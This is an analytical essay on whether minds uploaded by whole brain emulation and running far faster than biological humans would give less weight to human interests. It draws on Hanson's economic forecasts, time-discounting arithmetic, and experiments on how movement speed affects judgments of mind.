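# Would fast uploaded minds care about slow biological humans?

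## The question, its terms and the argument in outline

Mind uploading is the hypothetical copying of a person's mind into a computer. In the leading proposal, whole brain emulation, technicians would scan a person's brain finely enough to record its cells and their connections, then run a program that simulates the brain's activity from the moment of the scan onward. The running program, called an upload, would have that person's memories and character. A biological human is a person living in an ordinary body at ordinary speed. Most writing about uploads concerns whether they are possible, whether they would be conscious, and whether an upload would be the same person as the one scanned. A less familiar question is how uploads would regard biological humans. An upload might think thousands of times faster than a biological human, and there is an argument that uploads this fast would give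 less weight to the interests of people who seemed to them slow, distant and burdensome to deal with.

"Emulation" has a stricter meaning here than in ordinary speech. *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* (Zanichelli, Schons et al., 2025), a survey of the field, calls a model a simulation if it matches a brain's outputs by any means. It calls a model an emulation only if it produces those outputs through the same internal causes, at some chosen level of biological detail. Its example is a language model trained on someone's diary. The model may copy the diarist's style and opinions convincingly, but if asked about a childhood memory that the diary leaves out, it will probably make one up. An emulation of the diarist's brain would find the memory or report that it was gone. It would also have the diarist's blind spots and attachments, including those that nobody ever put into words, which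 a copy of the diarist's style need not share.

### Speed, and two kinds of time

Chemistry sets the speed of a living brain, while the speed of an uploaded mind depends on the computer running it. The program takes the state of every modelled cell at one moment, computes the state a tiny interval later, and repeats. If each step covers one millisecond of brain activity and the computer takes a millisecond to compute it, the upload thinks at the same speed as a biological human. If the computer does the same calculation in a microsecond, the upload thinks a thousand times faster, and if it takes longer than a millisecond, the upload thinks more slowly than the person it came from.

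The speed factor, S, expresses this as a ratio:

S = subjective time ÷ calendar time

Calendar time is time by the clock, and subjective time is time as a mind experiences it. This definition assumes that the same sequence of brain states feels equally long however fast a machine runs it. At S = 1,000, an upload lives through 1,000 subjective years in one calendar year. Each subjective year takes 8 hours and 46 minutes by the clock, about as long as a biological human's long night's sleep.

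The figure of 1,000 is an economist's guess. In *The Age of Em*, Hanson (2016) imagines a society of uploads, which he calls "ems", who typically run at that rate and can change speed by changing hardware. If he is right about the hardware, an upload could lower S as well as raise it.

Michael Andregg, who heads the brain-emulation company Eon Systems, gives a simpler reason to expect high speeds in Cuarto Poder's *Un experimento revolucionario*: transistors work billions of times faster than neurons. He has a company to promote, and the inference is loose, since a machine with fast transistors can still run a mind slowly if it spends its time moving data. Zanichelli and colleagues report that running even simplified models of mammalian brains in real time, which is only S = 1, strains present computers. Memory and the links between processors are bigger obstacles than arithmetic. They estimate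 that a mouse brain would need one to two terabytes of memory, while the large chip they use for comparison holds 288 gigabytes. A high speed factor is therefore a fairly bold claim about future machines, though nothing in the idea of an emulation rules it out.

### Regard, status, liking and action

Moral regard is the attention and weight that one agent actually gives to another's interests. Moral status is the weight that a being's interests ought to get, whatever anyone feels. Slaveholders gave the people they enslaved very little regard, but this did not reduce those people's moral status. The argument about uploads concerns regard. Proving that biological humans matter fully would not make any upload take notice of them, nor would an upload's disregard show that they matter less.

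An upload could also neglect biological humans without discounting their interests. If asked whether a biological stranger's pain matters as much as the same pain in another upload, she might say yes and mean it, yet go subjective decades without thinking about any biological human. Discounting means giving someone's interests less weight than the same interests would get in one's own kind, and an upload could do this while paying close attention to that person. A biological human who needed help might find it hard to tell whether they were being neglected or discounted.

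Regard is different from liking. A judge may detest a defendant and still weigh his interests carefully, while a family may adore a grandfather and ignore his wishes when they sell his house. Regard is also different from benevolent action, since people help others for pay or because the law requires it, and fail those they care about through tiredness or bad timing. So a psychologist who measures warmth towards slow things has not yet measured regard, and one who measures donations has measured regard mixed with many other influences.

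At S = 1,000 an upload has far more experience in a calendar year than a biological human does, and someone might infer that the upload's year counts for more. This inference resembles discounting, but an upload could draw it without bias, whether or not it is sound. She could give an hour of human pain the same weight as an hour of upload pain, each as the sufferer lives it, and then count hours. She would discount human interests only if she gave the human hour less weight because the human was slow.

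### The argument and its rival

With these terms in hand, the argument runs as follows.

1. Most uploads would run far faster than biological humans.
2. To such uploads, biological humans would seem nearly motionless and remote, and dealing with them would be costly.
3. Human beings tend to see less mind in what is slow or distant, or to feel less concern for it, and uploads would inherit this tendency.
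4. Nothing that uploads keep from their earlier lives, such as their origins, memories and ties, would make up for it.
5. So uploads would discount the interests of biological humans.

The conclusion requires all four premises. The first is a forecast about engineering and economics. The second depends on how uploads and humans interact as well as on speed. An upload who slowed down to talk, or who read letters and never watched a live face, might not experience humans as motionless. This premise gets its intuitive appeal from the image of a person standing as still as a plant, a comparison that the AI researcher Andrew Critch has made.

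Premise 3 combines several claims. One is that people today react in a certain way to slow things, which psychologists can test. Another is that uploads would react in the same way, which follows from what an emulation is, at least on their first day. But slowness and distance are different, and evidence about one is not evidence about the other. Likewise, evidence that people judge something to have little mind is not evidence that they care little about it. A parent may think that not much is going on in a sleeping infant's mind and still care about the infant just as much.

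Premise 4 looks vulnerable, because a single sufficient counterweight would refute it. Its defender can fall back on the weaker claim that what uploads keep would make up for only part of the loss, but then the conclusion is only that uploads would discount human interests somewhat. This would hardly be new, since most people already do much more for their neighbours than for strangers abroad. The size of the discount therefore matters at least as much as whether there would be one.

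People often add to these five claims that uploads would treat biological humans badly. This does not follow from the conclusion that uploads would discount human interests. People who are indifferent to one another mostly leave one another alone. Low regard would lead to harm only if uploads had power over biological humans and laws and contracts failed to prevent it. Uploads would also need either something to gain from using that power or enough control over human affairs to make neglect dangerous. The claim about bad treatment therefore needs its own evidence, and refuting it would not refute the claim that uploads would discount human interests.

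The opposing view starts from the same fact about emulation. An upload begins as a human being. She has a memory of embodiment, meaning that she remembers living in a biological body at ordinary speed, so she knows from experience that a slow life is a full one. She would not conclude that there was nobody behind a face that seemed frozen, because her own was once just as slow. Her parents and friends may still be living that life. An emulation faithful enough to carry over a bias against slow things would also carry over her love for her brother and her belief that people matter equally. She would also understand why humans looked still to her, and people who know the cause of a misleading impression can often allow for it. On this view, anyone who believes that uploads would discount slow humans has to explain why a change of speed, in a mind otherwise the same, would undo this understanding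 and these attachments and beliefs.

Both sides therefore assume that uploading copies a mind faithfully, and neither can apply that assumption selectively. A defender of the argument cannot claim that the copy keeps a person's biases but loses their attachments. She can still appeal to what happens later, over subjective centuries among other fast minds, or to changes that uploads make in themselves. *A case that whole brain emulation research is net harmful*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, contains both lines of thought. According to the essay, an uploaded human would be very powerful through fast and self-modified cognition and also "disconnected from humanity", but would still be, in a sense, an artificial general intelligence with mostly the right aims.

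Some neuroscientists doubt that an upload could have the relevant kind of fidelity without a body. "I am my body as much as I am my thoughts," says Caitlin Lienkaemper, one of six researchers who give their views in the McGovern Institute's *Can (and should) consciousness be uploaded to a machine?* If she is right, a brain scan might lose some of the attachments the opposing view relies on, but it might equally lose some of the biases.

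### Why the evidence is indirect

We can't settle the question by asking an upload, because nobody has come close to emulating a human brain. Davy Deng, another of the McGovern Institute researchers, points out that scientists have failed to emulate even the brain activity of the worm *C. elegans*, although they have its complete wiring diagram. In September 2026, Berg, Beckett and colleagues published a wiring map of a male fruit fly's central nervous system in *Sexual dimorphism in the complete Drosophila male central nervous system connectome*. In *A connectomics milestone*, Januszewski and Jain (2026) count over 166,000 neurons in the map, more than in any earlier brain map, and say that modelling the 86 billion in a human brain "remains out of reach".

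A map of a brain's connections is only part of an emulation. It gives the number of connections between cells but leaves out the exact strength and delay of each connection and the electrical properties of the cells (Mineault, 2026, *Are flies playing Beat Saber?*). Eon Systems announced in March 2026 that it had uploaded a fruit fly, but according to Preserving Hope's *No, we haven’t uploaded a fly yet*, the brain model only issued commands such as "go forward", and a ready-made controller moved the legs. Researchers at the University of Washington then got a virtual fly body to walk under the control of a model of a worm's nervous system, so the walking is weak evidence that a fly's brain was copied. Eon's own head of engineering concedes, in The Transmitter's *‘Digital sphinx’ raises questions about connectome models*, that the company's fly is not a full copy. *State of Brain Emulation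 2025 at a glance* (2025) suggests that brains with fewer than a million neurons could be emulated within the decade, while the Allen Institute's *How far are we from a human brain simulation* describes a human one as "likely a few decades away".

The remaining evidence comes by analogy from present-day people: how they judge things that move very slowly, how distance affects their concern, and whether their attachments survive long separation. The analogy is good for an upload in her first subjective week, because she is a working copy of such a person. It weakens with every subjective year she spends in surroundings no biological human has known, and with every change she makes to herself.

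The slowness in an experiment should also resemble the slowness in the forecast. A film at a tenth of normal speed shows a viewer what S = 10 would look like, but the viewer's reaction may not grow, or even persist, at S = 1,000. What the slow thing is matters even more. Someone who sees little mind in a snail may be right, and has no experience of being a snail to draw on. An upload would know that the slow creature had a human mind. Experiments in which participants know that the slow party is a person are therefore much closer to her case, and closer still if they know that person well. The choice of measure matters too, because participants give up nothing by rating how much something thinks, and concern shows best when they have something to give up.

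In MIT IDE's *Q&A With Robin Hanson* (2016), Hanson, an economist, expects most uploads to be copies of the best few hundred humans. If something like that happened, the average reaction of a large sample would be a poor guide to how uploads would react, because a tendency that shows up reliably across thousands of participants might be missing or unusually strong in the few people chosen for copying.

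## Contact and waiting when one side runs a thousand times faster

The claim that most uploads would run far faster than biological humans rests largely on Hanson's economic argument, which begins with the cost of speed. Brain cells are slow, but billions of them work at the same time, so an emulation can divide the work among many processors. An upload with twice as many processors thinks about twice as fast, for about twice the price. Hanson expects cost to stay roughly proportional to speed from a millionth of human speed up to a million times human speed, and perhaps beyond. Within that range, ten hours of an upload's thought costs an employer about the same at S = 1 as at S = 1,000, but at S = 1,000 she finishes in 36 seconds.

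### How fast uploads would run

Hanson reaches the upper figure in two ways in *Scales*, a chapter of *The Age of Em*. First, he compares signal speeds. Nerve fibres carry signals at 0.5 to 120 metres per second, while signals in circuit boards travel at about half the speed of light, which is one million to 300 million times faster. Second, he compares computing speeds. A neuron usually takes at least 20 milliseconds to react, and the fastest circuits switch about ten billion times faster. If a program needed 10,000 switching cycles to work out whether a neuron fires, the emulation would run a million times faster than a brain. The 10,000 is an assumption, since nobody has written the program. Hanson adds that the speedup could be lower if energy and cooling were expensive.

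He expects uploads to run only about a thousand times faster, even if a million is affordable. On the podcast The Jim Rutt Show, he explains this figure by the length of a career. He thinks an economy of uploads would double roughly every month. At S = 1,000, a month lasts 83 subjective years, and he expects a mind to become too inflexible to compete with younger ones after about a subjective century. Slower uploads would see their jobs change before their careers ended.

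Distance discourages higher speeds, because two people can talk naturally only if signals pass between them faster than they can react. Light travels 15 kilometres and back in a ten-thousandth of a second, which an upload at S = 1,000 would experience as a tenth of a second. Hanson therefore gives 15 kilometres, enough to cover a fair-sized city, as the limit for meetings at that speed. At S = 1,000,000 the limit would be 15 metres.

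In the career argument, the speed factor depends on a forecast of extraordinary economic growth. Hanson's rule is roughly one subjective century per doubling of the economy. If the economy doubles every 15 years, as he says today's does, the rule gives an S of about 7. A human's three-second sentence would then last 21 subjective seconds, which would be tiresome but still recognizable as a person talking. Doubt about the monthly doubling is therefore a reason to doubt S = 1,000, though competing firms would still have some reason to run their uploads fast.

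Others have proposed much higher speeds. The engineer Keith Henson, whose case appears in *Henson On Ems*, likens the brain to a computer running at about 200 cycles per second, so ordinary hardware could run it a million times faster. He thinks people would want the speed because intelligence is sexually attractive. But he also notes that, because signals can't travel faster than light, one part of a mind running that fast might not know what another part was doing. A society of such minds might break into smaller units, as the Roman Empire did partly because its communications failed.

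An upload at S = 1,000,000 would also cost as much to run as a thousand uploads at S = 1,000, so an employer would want her only where one unbroken train of thought was worth more than a thousand separate ones. She would live through a subjective century, and with it her whole career, in 53 minutes. A few minds might run this fast for special purposes, but it is hard to see why most would.

Speeds vary even in Hanson's forecast. In *Variations*, another chapter of the book, he predicts that the first uploads will run near human speed and that typical uploads will early on move to a common speed within a factor of four of 1,000 times human speed. After that, typical speeds might slowly fall as cities grow and signals take longer to cross them. At any one time, he expects uploads to cluster at standard speeds, each about eight times as fast as the one below it, with managers and programmers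 among the fast.

The slowest uploads would be far slower than any biological human. *Time flies when robots rule the earth* (Grace, 2015) explains how Hanson estimated their speed. Halving an upload's speed halves the cost of computation but not the cost of memory, because a slow mind needs as much storage as a fast one. Slowing down therefore saves little once memory is the main expense. Hanson's middle estimate is that this happens at a ten-billionth of human speed, though the figure could be several powers of ten higher or lower. An upload running at that speed since the beginning of the universe would have experienced about a year.

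Many slow uploads would be retired fast ones, since Hanson expects uploads to retire within a few subjective centuries and slow retirement costs very little. So a fast upload would know some slow uploads and expect to become one, which would give her a selfish reason to want slow minds treated decently. I would not put much weight on this reason, because people today expect to grow old, yet many old people are lonely. In *The Ghosts Of Em*, Hanson compares slow retirees to ghosts and to others whom people see as "less alive", partly because they take so long to respond.

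If Hanson is right about growth, most working uploads would run fast, but those who dealt with biological humans all day probably would not. At S = 1,000, such an upload would spend nearly all her thinking time waiting for the next word, and her employer would save money by running her near S = 1. The uploads who met humans most would then see them at roughly normal speed. Managers, who would run fast, could make decisions that affected humans without meeting any.

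### What a fast upload would see and hear

Hanson allows for a factor of four either way, so the common speed could be between 250 and 4,000 times human speed. The table shows how long some ordinary human events would last for an upload across that range.

| Event in a human's life | S = 250 | S = 1,000 | S = 4,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A three-second sentence | 12.5 minutes | 50 minutes | 3 hours 20 minutes |
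| A ten-minute telephone call | 1.7 days | 7 days | 4 weeks |
| Eight hours' sleep | 2.7 months | 11 months | 3.7 years |
| A calendar day | 8 months | 2.7 years | 11 years |

The idea that the living world would look motionless to a faster observer is older than computers. In an 1860 lecture, the biologist Karl Ernst von Baer asked how nature would look to people whose lives ran at a different rate. He estimated that a person takes in six to ten separate impressions per second, and argued that we judge how fast everything else is by this inner rate. He then imagined a person whose 80-year life was cut to a thousandth of its length, 29 days, and whose pulse and perception were a thousand times faster. This person could follow a bullet with his eyes. If he were born at the new moon, he would see the moon grow full and shrink again, and in old age he would conclude that it had gone for good.

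Von Baer then divided the lifespan by a thousand again, giving a second person who lives for about 40 minutes. To this person, grass and flowers never seem to change, and animals move so slowly that he can only infer their motion, as we infer the motion of the stars. Von Baer says the whole living world would seem lifeless to him except for his fellow humans, who are as quick as he is. The argument about uploads rests on a very similar thought, but von Baer wanted to show that animals and plants look permanent to us only because we measure them by so short a unit.

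William James, the American psychologist, retold von Baer's story in 1890 but combined its two cases. His creature lives a thousand times faster than we do, for a little under a month, yet it cannot see animals move and the sun seems to stand still. In von Baer's version, movement becomes invisible only at a million times our speed. That version is the better guide for uploads at S = 1,000, who would still see a human cross a room, at roughly the pace of a snail.

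Von Baer's creatures are also fast from birth and die within the month. They have never seen a winter, and they hardly believe earlier generations' records of snow. An upload at S = 1,000 remembers both winters and ordinary conversation. Unlike the creatures, who rely on their own eyes, she sees the human world entirely through equipment and has some choice about how it reaches her.

### Ways of talking across the gap

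Suppose an upload at S = 1,000 wants to talk to her biological brother. If she listens to him live, a three-second sentence lasts 50 subjective minutes, and his voice is too low for her to hear because its pitch is a thousand times lower. She could do other things while he speaks and return when he finishes, much as people used to play chess by post. A ten-minute conversation would still last about a week for her, but it would take very little of her attention.

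If they write letters, she never has to watch him move slowly. If he replies four and a half hours after she writes, she has waited about six months, roughly as long as a letter took to sail from London to Calcutta. If he replies the next day, she has waited nearly three years. He would also struggle to keep up with her letters. If she wrote once a subjective week, he would receive about 143 a day. She would have to save up her news and select from it, and he would never hear about most of what happened to her.

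Recordings let her see and hear him as she used to. He films a ten-minute message and she plays it a thousand times faster than he filmed it, so it lasts ten subjective minutes for her. Playback would take few resources. But she can't interrupt him or see his expression change at something she says, and she still has to wait a subjective week while he films the message.

She could slow down to have a real conversation. Because cost is proportional to speed, an hour at S = 1 uses only a thousandth of the computing she would otherwise use, so the visit would be cheap even if moving to slower hardware added a fee. The bigger drawback is the time she would miss with her fast friends, who live through six weeks for every hour she is away. If she spends a weekend with her brother, they will have aged five and a half years when she returns. In a week she would miss 19 years with them, and probably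 lose her job. Hanson nevertheless lists other "speed cultures" among the exotic places that uploads might visit, so he evidently thinks some would make such trips for pleasure.

A slower copy avoids that loss. The upload could copy herself, run the copy at S = 1 and send her to see the brother, at a thousandth of the cost of running the original. The copy would remember their childhood as well as the original does, and the brother wouldn't seem slow to her. But she would be a separate person, and Hanson treats merging minds as a departure from his main scenario, so the original would get a report of the visit without any memory of it. If the copy stayed for a calendar year, she would age one year while the original aged a thousand. If her life ended with the visit, as most copies' lives do in Hanson's forecast, only the brother would remember it.

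Biological humans would look frozen only to an upload who watched a live picture without adjusting it, and she would have little reason to do that. No method removes the time a human takes to say, decide or do something. An upload can wait, slow down and give up her place among fast minds for a while, or leave the contact to somebody else. The premise that biological humans would be burdensome to deal with is stronger than the premise that they would look motionless.

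### Waiting for results

Playback does nothing to speed up a human life. If an upload pays for an operation that will let her brother walk properly in a year's time, the benefit is 1,000 subjective years away from her. People usually value a benefit less because it comes later, which economists call time preference. Let hers be mild, at 1% per subjective year. Under the standard exponential rule, each year of delay removes the same fraction of the value that remains:

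weight = 0.99^D, where D is the delay in subjective years

With D = 1,000, the weight is about 0.00004. A benefit she would value at 100,000 if it came today is worth about 4 to her if it comes a calendar year from now. Its value to her halves with every 69 subjective years of delay, or 25 calendar days.

People's actual choices often fit a hyperbolic rule better. On this rule the first years of delay cost the most and later ones progressively less:

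weight = 1 ÷ (1 + 0.01 × D)

The same benefit now keeps about 9% of its value, roughly two thousand times what the exponential rule leaves. For help that arrives the next day, both rules leave about 97%. Time preference of this kind would hardly reduce the value of emergency aid, but it would greatly reduce the value of schooling or preventive medicine. Nobody has tested either rule on a person facing a wait of a thousand years, so the gap between the two figures is a fair measure of our uncertainty.

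Both calculations apply the upload's clock to someone else's welfare, and it is doubtful whether she should do that. If waiting is bad because it is unpleasant to live through, the wait that matters is her brother's, which lasts one year. At a discount of 1% per year lived, the operation keeps 99% of its value. If she moved to slower hardware and ran at S = 1 from then on, the same operation would be worth more than 20,000 times as much by her clock, although nothing about her brother or his leg would have changed. The discount must therefore reflect her own impatience to see the result. She might still act on that impatience, as people do when they give to causes that show quick results.

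Even so, the upload would be discounting distant benefits, which is not quite the same as discounting human interests. She would give equally little weight to another upload's benefit if it lay 1,000 subjective years ahead. Humans would lose out because benefits to them take so long to arrive. That is little comfort to the brother, but it calls for a different remedy. Somebody could arrange for the upload to see progress sooner, or have her commit the money in advance.

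A perfectly patient upload might also have reasons to delay. If Hanson's economy doubles every month, money invested for a calendar year grows about 4,000-fold, or about 0.8% per subjective year, close to the 1% in the example. She could invest now and help far more people later. That gives her a reason to postpone spending, but it doesn't make her brother's pain next year less important than his pain today. She could also repeat this reasoning every month and never help anyone. Uncertainty is a better reason to discount future benefits. Hanson suggests that the era of uploads might last only a calendar year or two, so a benefit promised for next year may never arrive.

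Minds that expected to live for thousands of years might not keep an annual discount rate of 1%. That rate does limited damage over a human life, since a benefit 80 years away keeps 45% of its value. Over 1,000 subjective years, it would lead an upload to sacrifice nearly everything in her later life for a small pleasure now. She would have good reason to become more patient, and patient uploads would end up with most of the savings. Hanson expects upload culture to favour long-term thinking.

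But he also expects most uploads to have short lives or limited careers. If a career lasted a subjective century, ten generations of workers would finish theirs within the brother's year, and the upload who paid for his operation would have stopped work long before the year ended. If she retired to S = 1 after her first hundred years, she would live through the remaining 47 weeks at her brother's pace. Her whole wait would then be only about 101 subjective years, and even under the exponential rule the benefit would keep 36% of its value.

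## How people judge minds that move too slowly or too fast

An upload might give biological humans less weight because she came to think that less was going on in their heads. Psychologists use the term "mind perception" for judging whether, and how much, another being thinks and feels. People can't observe another mind directly, so they rely on cues such as a face, a voice or a purposeful movement, and they usually decide within seconds. They also judge by degrees, and most people would credit a frog with some mind and a dog with more.

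In 2007 Gray, Gray and Wegner proposed that these judgements vary along two dimensions. Agency is the capacity to plan, remember, communicate and control oneself. Experience is the capacity to feel things like hunger, pain, rage and joy. According to Zhuzha's summary of their findings in *Attributing Mind to Others* (2011), people rated a five-month-old baby high on experience and much lower on agency. They thought God had a great deal of agency and almost no experience, and that a frog had very little agency and some experience.

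People look for agency before they blame someone or trust him with a task, whereas experience gives them a reason to care what happens to a being for its own sake, since a being that feels nothing cannot be hurt. Someone who thinks her neighbour is dim might stop asking his advice, but she would still call an ambulance for him. She would have much less reason to call one if she thought he could not suffer. So slowness would reduce an upload's concern for humans by changing how she sees their minds only if it made them seem less able to feel, and most of the experiments on speed asked participants about thinking.

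### Four tests of speed and mind

The philosopher Daniel Dennett suggested in 1996 that people see more mind in things that move at about human speed than in slower or faster ones. Morewedge, Preston and Wegner called this tendency timescale bias and reported four tests of it in *Timescale Bias in the Attribution of Mind* (2007).

Morewedge and colleagues began by surveying 240 students and passers-by about 22 things: humans, 17 other animals, three plants and a rock. Each person rated ten or eleven of them, marking one line to show how fast the thing moved and another to show how much it seemed to have a mind. The further its speed was from a human's, the less mind people saw in it, with correlations between −0.44 and −0.63 in the three groups surveyed. Rocks and plants would produce some correlation by themselves, so the researchers also looked at the animals alone. A curve that peaked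 at middle speeds accounted for 37% of the variation in how much mind the animals seemed to have, compared with 6% for a straight line. The weight of an animal's brain did not predict its rating. The curve remained when they excluded the group that had rated cats, dogs and other domestic animals. But animals that differ in speed, such as wolves and turtles, also differ in many other ways, and a survey cannot separate the effects of these differences.

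The other three studies therefore changed the speed and kept the rest as similar as possible. In one, 63 students watched nine films of robots, moving shapes and toy figures. The medium version of each film matched the rhythm of a human walk. The slow versions ran at 0.07 to 0.45 times that speed, and the fast versions at 2.5 to 8 times. Each student saw three films at each speed and rated how conscious, intentional, thoughtful and intelligent the moving thing seemed. Students saw the most mind at medium speed and were especially reluctant to see it in the fastest things, perhaps because these looked automatic. If so, biological humans might make the same mistake about uploads. However, the fast films lasted three seconds on average and the slow ones 88, so students had very little time to find signs of thought in the fast ones.

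For the third study, the researchers filmed real people walking along a busy street and asked 49 students to judge them. Each student watched three films of different people, one walking at about 0.67 metres per second, one at about 1.35 (a normal walking speed) and one at about 2.03. The speed shown first varied between students. Students rated how competent, intelligent and smart each walker seemed, and how much each seemed to have a mind. They rated normal walkers highest and slow walkers lowest. Normal walkers still scored highest when the researchers counted only the first film each student saw, so students were not just ranking the three people against one another, although this left only about 16 students for each speed. Three of the four questions were about ability, so a slow walker could score badly on them by seeming unintelligent, and none of the questions was about whether the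 walker could feel anything.

In the last study, 94 students each watched one version of a 35-second cartoon in which a purple blob oozed down a city street, eating a stop sign, a car and a bicycle. The blob moved identically in every version, but the people in the background moved at its pace, a third of its pace or 3.3 times its pace. Students attributed the most mind to the blob when the people matched its speed. Neither the blob's speed nor the difficulty of following it changed, so students must have judged it against the people near it. This is the main reason for thinking that relative speed matters. But the result is weak, because the background accounted for about 4% of the variation in the ratings, and a difference this large would turn up by chance about one time in twenty even if the background had no effect.

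### Less mind, or less favour?

The students who watched the street films may simply have liked people who walked at a normal speed better, and so rated them higher on every good quality, including being "competent", "intelligent" and "smart". Psychologists call this a halo effect. The best-known example is assuming that good-looking people are also kind or clever. *Timescale Halo* (Hernandez, Preston and Hepler, 2014) proposed that this effect explains the bias against slow and fast walkers. Preston was also one of the three researchers who wrote up the original research.

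The two explanations predict different judgments of bad qualities, because scheming takes as much thought as planning. If people see more mind in someone walking at normal speed, they should think her more capable of both scheming and planning. If they merely favour her, they should think her better at planning and less inclined to scheme.

Hernandez and colleagues first ran a pilot study in which 51 students at the University of Illinois watched the original street films. The walkers moved at about 1, 3.2 and 5 miles an hour. Students rated each walker's capacity for eleven things on a scale from 1 to 7, with these average results:

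| Capacity | Slow walker | Average walker | Fast walker |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attention | 4.18 | 5.04 | 4.80 |
| Being conscious | 5.16 | 5.24 | 5.22 |
| Planning | 4.12 | 4.98 | 4.59 |
| Being rational | 4.45 | 4.96 | 4.80 |
| Being passionate | 3.84 | 4.69 | 4.92 |
| Being sentimental | 4.18 | 4.53 | 4.53 |
| Warmth | 3.78 | 4.73 | 4.20 |
| Feeling pleasure | 4.04 | 4.94 | 4.41 |
| Being deceptive | 4.18 | 4.24 | 4.33 |
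| Feeling pain | 5.06 | 4.86 | 4.82 |
| Being irritable | 4.78 | 3.92 | 4.04 |

The researchers counted the first eight traits as good and the last three as bad. Slow walkers averaged 4.22 on the good traits, against 4.89 for normal walkers, but scored higher on the bad traits, at 4.67 against 4.34. A halo effect would produce this pattern, but the evidence from the bad traits is rather weak. Nearly all of the rise comes from irritability, and deceptiveness, which is the best test because it requires thought, hardly changes. Pain counts as bad because people would rather not have it, but the capacity to suffer is not a character fault, and it is unclear why disliking someone would lead people to think he has more of it.

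The rows on pain and consciousness matter most for uploads. Students rated slow walkers at least as able to feel pain as anyone else, and almost exactly as conscious. Hernandez and colleagues tested the averages for groups of traits, not single rows, so the small rise for pain may be noise. If slow people seemed less able to suffer, the pain rating should have been lower, but it was not.

The figure for pleasure did fall, by 0.9 of a point, and pleasure is as much a part of experience as pain. An upload who reacted like these students might avoid hurting people but think making them happy was hardly worth the trouble. More probably, the students were judging the walker's mood, since someone trudging along a busy pavement can look tired or miserable.

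The larger study that followed supports this reading. In it, 96 students rated the same films on sixteen traits, split evenly between good and bad and between thinking and feeling. By far the largest increases for slow walkers were in loneliness (5.31, against 4.00 for normal walkers) and nervousness (4.91, against 3.84). Viewers who see a stranger as lonely are crediting him with a good deal of inner life, and may well feel sorry for him.

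On average, slow walkers again scored lower on good traits (4.24 against 4.59) and higher on bad ones (4.21 against 3.92). Students also reported how positive they felt towards each walker. This feeling accounted for 63% of the link between an abnormal pace and bad traits, but only 22% of the link with good traits, so a halo effect explains only part of the result. Students also thought slow walkers were more patient than normal ones and just as clever, though less smart and less helpful. They probably wouldn't have made such distinctions if they were merely marking down people they disliked.

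For human walkers, the evidence points to a mild disfavour, of between a third and two thirds of a point on a seven-point scale, and to some guesses about mood and ability. It gives little support to the idea that slow people seem to lack a mind. The original bias may still hold for robots and cartoon blobs, which Hernandez and colleagues did not test. Viewers have reason to doubt whether those have minds at all, whereas an upload would have no such doubt about a human.

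### Whose pace sets the standard

An upload at S = 1,000 could judge a human's speed against her own pace, the pace of the people around him, or her memory of ordinary life. Every human is extremely slow compared with her, but a man walking to work is normal compared with the crowd around him. If she goes by memory, he looks slow on live video and normal on a sped-up recording. The timescale bias would count heavily against humans only if she judged them by her own pace or that of the fast minds she lived among.

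The blob experiment suggests that people judge speed against the surrounding crowd, but all its participants lived at the same speed, so we can't infer from it what a fast observer would do. Morewedge and colleagues left the question open, though they expected both local habits and the observer's own state to matter. For example, someone in a hurry may think the people in her way are mindless, and a tired person may think the same of people who push past.

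As a check before the blob experiment, the researchers showed the films to 32 other people and asked about the cartoon humans. These viewers noticed that the humans moved more slowly in one film than in the others, but they saw just as much mind in them. With only about ten viewers per film, the check could easily have missed a modest difference. Still, the result is relevant to uploads, because a street where all the humans are equally slow is close to what an upload would see.

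Zhuzha's undergraduate thesis at Union College in New York State directly tested whether the observer's own pace affects these judgments. She asked each student to drop a questionnaire in a box down the hall and secretly timed the walk. The student then watched a film of someone walking at 3.92, 4.66 or 5.72 kilometres per hour and rated the walker on 19 mental capacities. Among the 64 students whose answers she analysed, how closely the walker's pace matched the student's own made no difference to the ratings. The original bias did not appear either. Slow and medium walkers both averaged 5.08 out of 7, and fast walkers averaged 5.14.

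This is weak evidence against either idea. Zhuzha had only about 20 students for each speed, and she analysed only the first of the two films that each student watched. Her fastest walker was less than one and a half times as fast as her slowest, and people see all three speeds every day. She also filmed on an empty street so that other pedestrians would not make the walker stand out. If viewers judge a walker against a crowd, removing the crowd should remove the bias, so even a much larger version of her study would not rule out that explanation.

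When Zhuzha asked the same students about typical slow and fast walkers in general, they rated the slow ones as having less mind, by about a third of a point. But a student's view of typical walkers did not predict how they rated the person on the screen. A prejudice about slow people in general may have little effect once there is a particular person to look at. An upload who dealt with humans mainly as a population would not have that check on its prejudice.

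People's sense of normal speed can also shift. Mather and Breivik (2020), in *Is the perception of intent by association football officials influenced by video*, describe experiments in which people watched slow motion. Afterwards, action at normal speed looked up to 30% faster than it was, and slow motion looked fairly normal. An upload who had spent years among fast minds might come to see their pace as normal and find humans stranger than she did at first. Watching humans for a long time could partly reverse the change. Nobody knows whether this kind of adjustment could extend to a 1,000-fold difference in speed.

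Morewedge and colleagues also suggest that the bias arises because we think about other minds to predict what their owners will do next. We gain little by predicting something so slow that we can always get out of its way, or so fast that we can neither catch nor escape it. If they are right, an upload would attend to human minds when she needed to know what humans were about to do. Zhuzha describes an experiment by Waytz and colleagues in which people saw more mind in a robot when they could earn money by predicting its behaviour. An upload whose electricity depended on a human engineer would have a similar motive to think about his intentions, however long he took to act on them.

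### Slow motion and intent

In other experiments, slowing a person down on video made viewers see more mind in him. For *Slow Motion Increases Perceived Intent* (2016), Caruso, Burns and Converse showed people surveillance footage of a real murder or a violent tackle in American football. Across four experiments with 1,610 participants, those who watched in slow motion tended to judge the act more intentional than those who watched at normal speed, partly because they felt that the man had had more time to think. According to Chicago Booth's *Slow-Motion Video Makes Juries More Likely to Convict*, this held even when viewers knew how much time had really passed. In WTTW's *Actions Seen as More Intentional in Slow Motion, Study Finds*, Caruso explains that showing people both versions reduced the effect but did not remove it.

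Later researchers have had mixed results. Hüttner, Sperl and Schroeger (2023), in *Slow motion bias*, showed people four basketball fouls at full, half and quarter speed, having fixed their method and main sample in advance. The 40 people in that sample judged the fouls more intentional at quarter speed than at full speed, with an effect size (d) of 0.48. This is the difference between two averages in standard deviations; researchers usually call 0.2 small and 0.8 large. Among all 102 participants, the effect size was 0.28. Half speed made no clear difference.

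Some of these participants saw a label on the film giving its speed. Hüttner and colleagues had expected the label to remove the bias, but in the full sample slow motion raised ratings of intent by about as much with the label as without it. The people in that sample who saw the label rated the fouls as less intentional overall.

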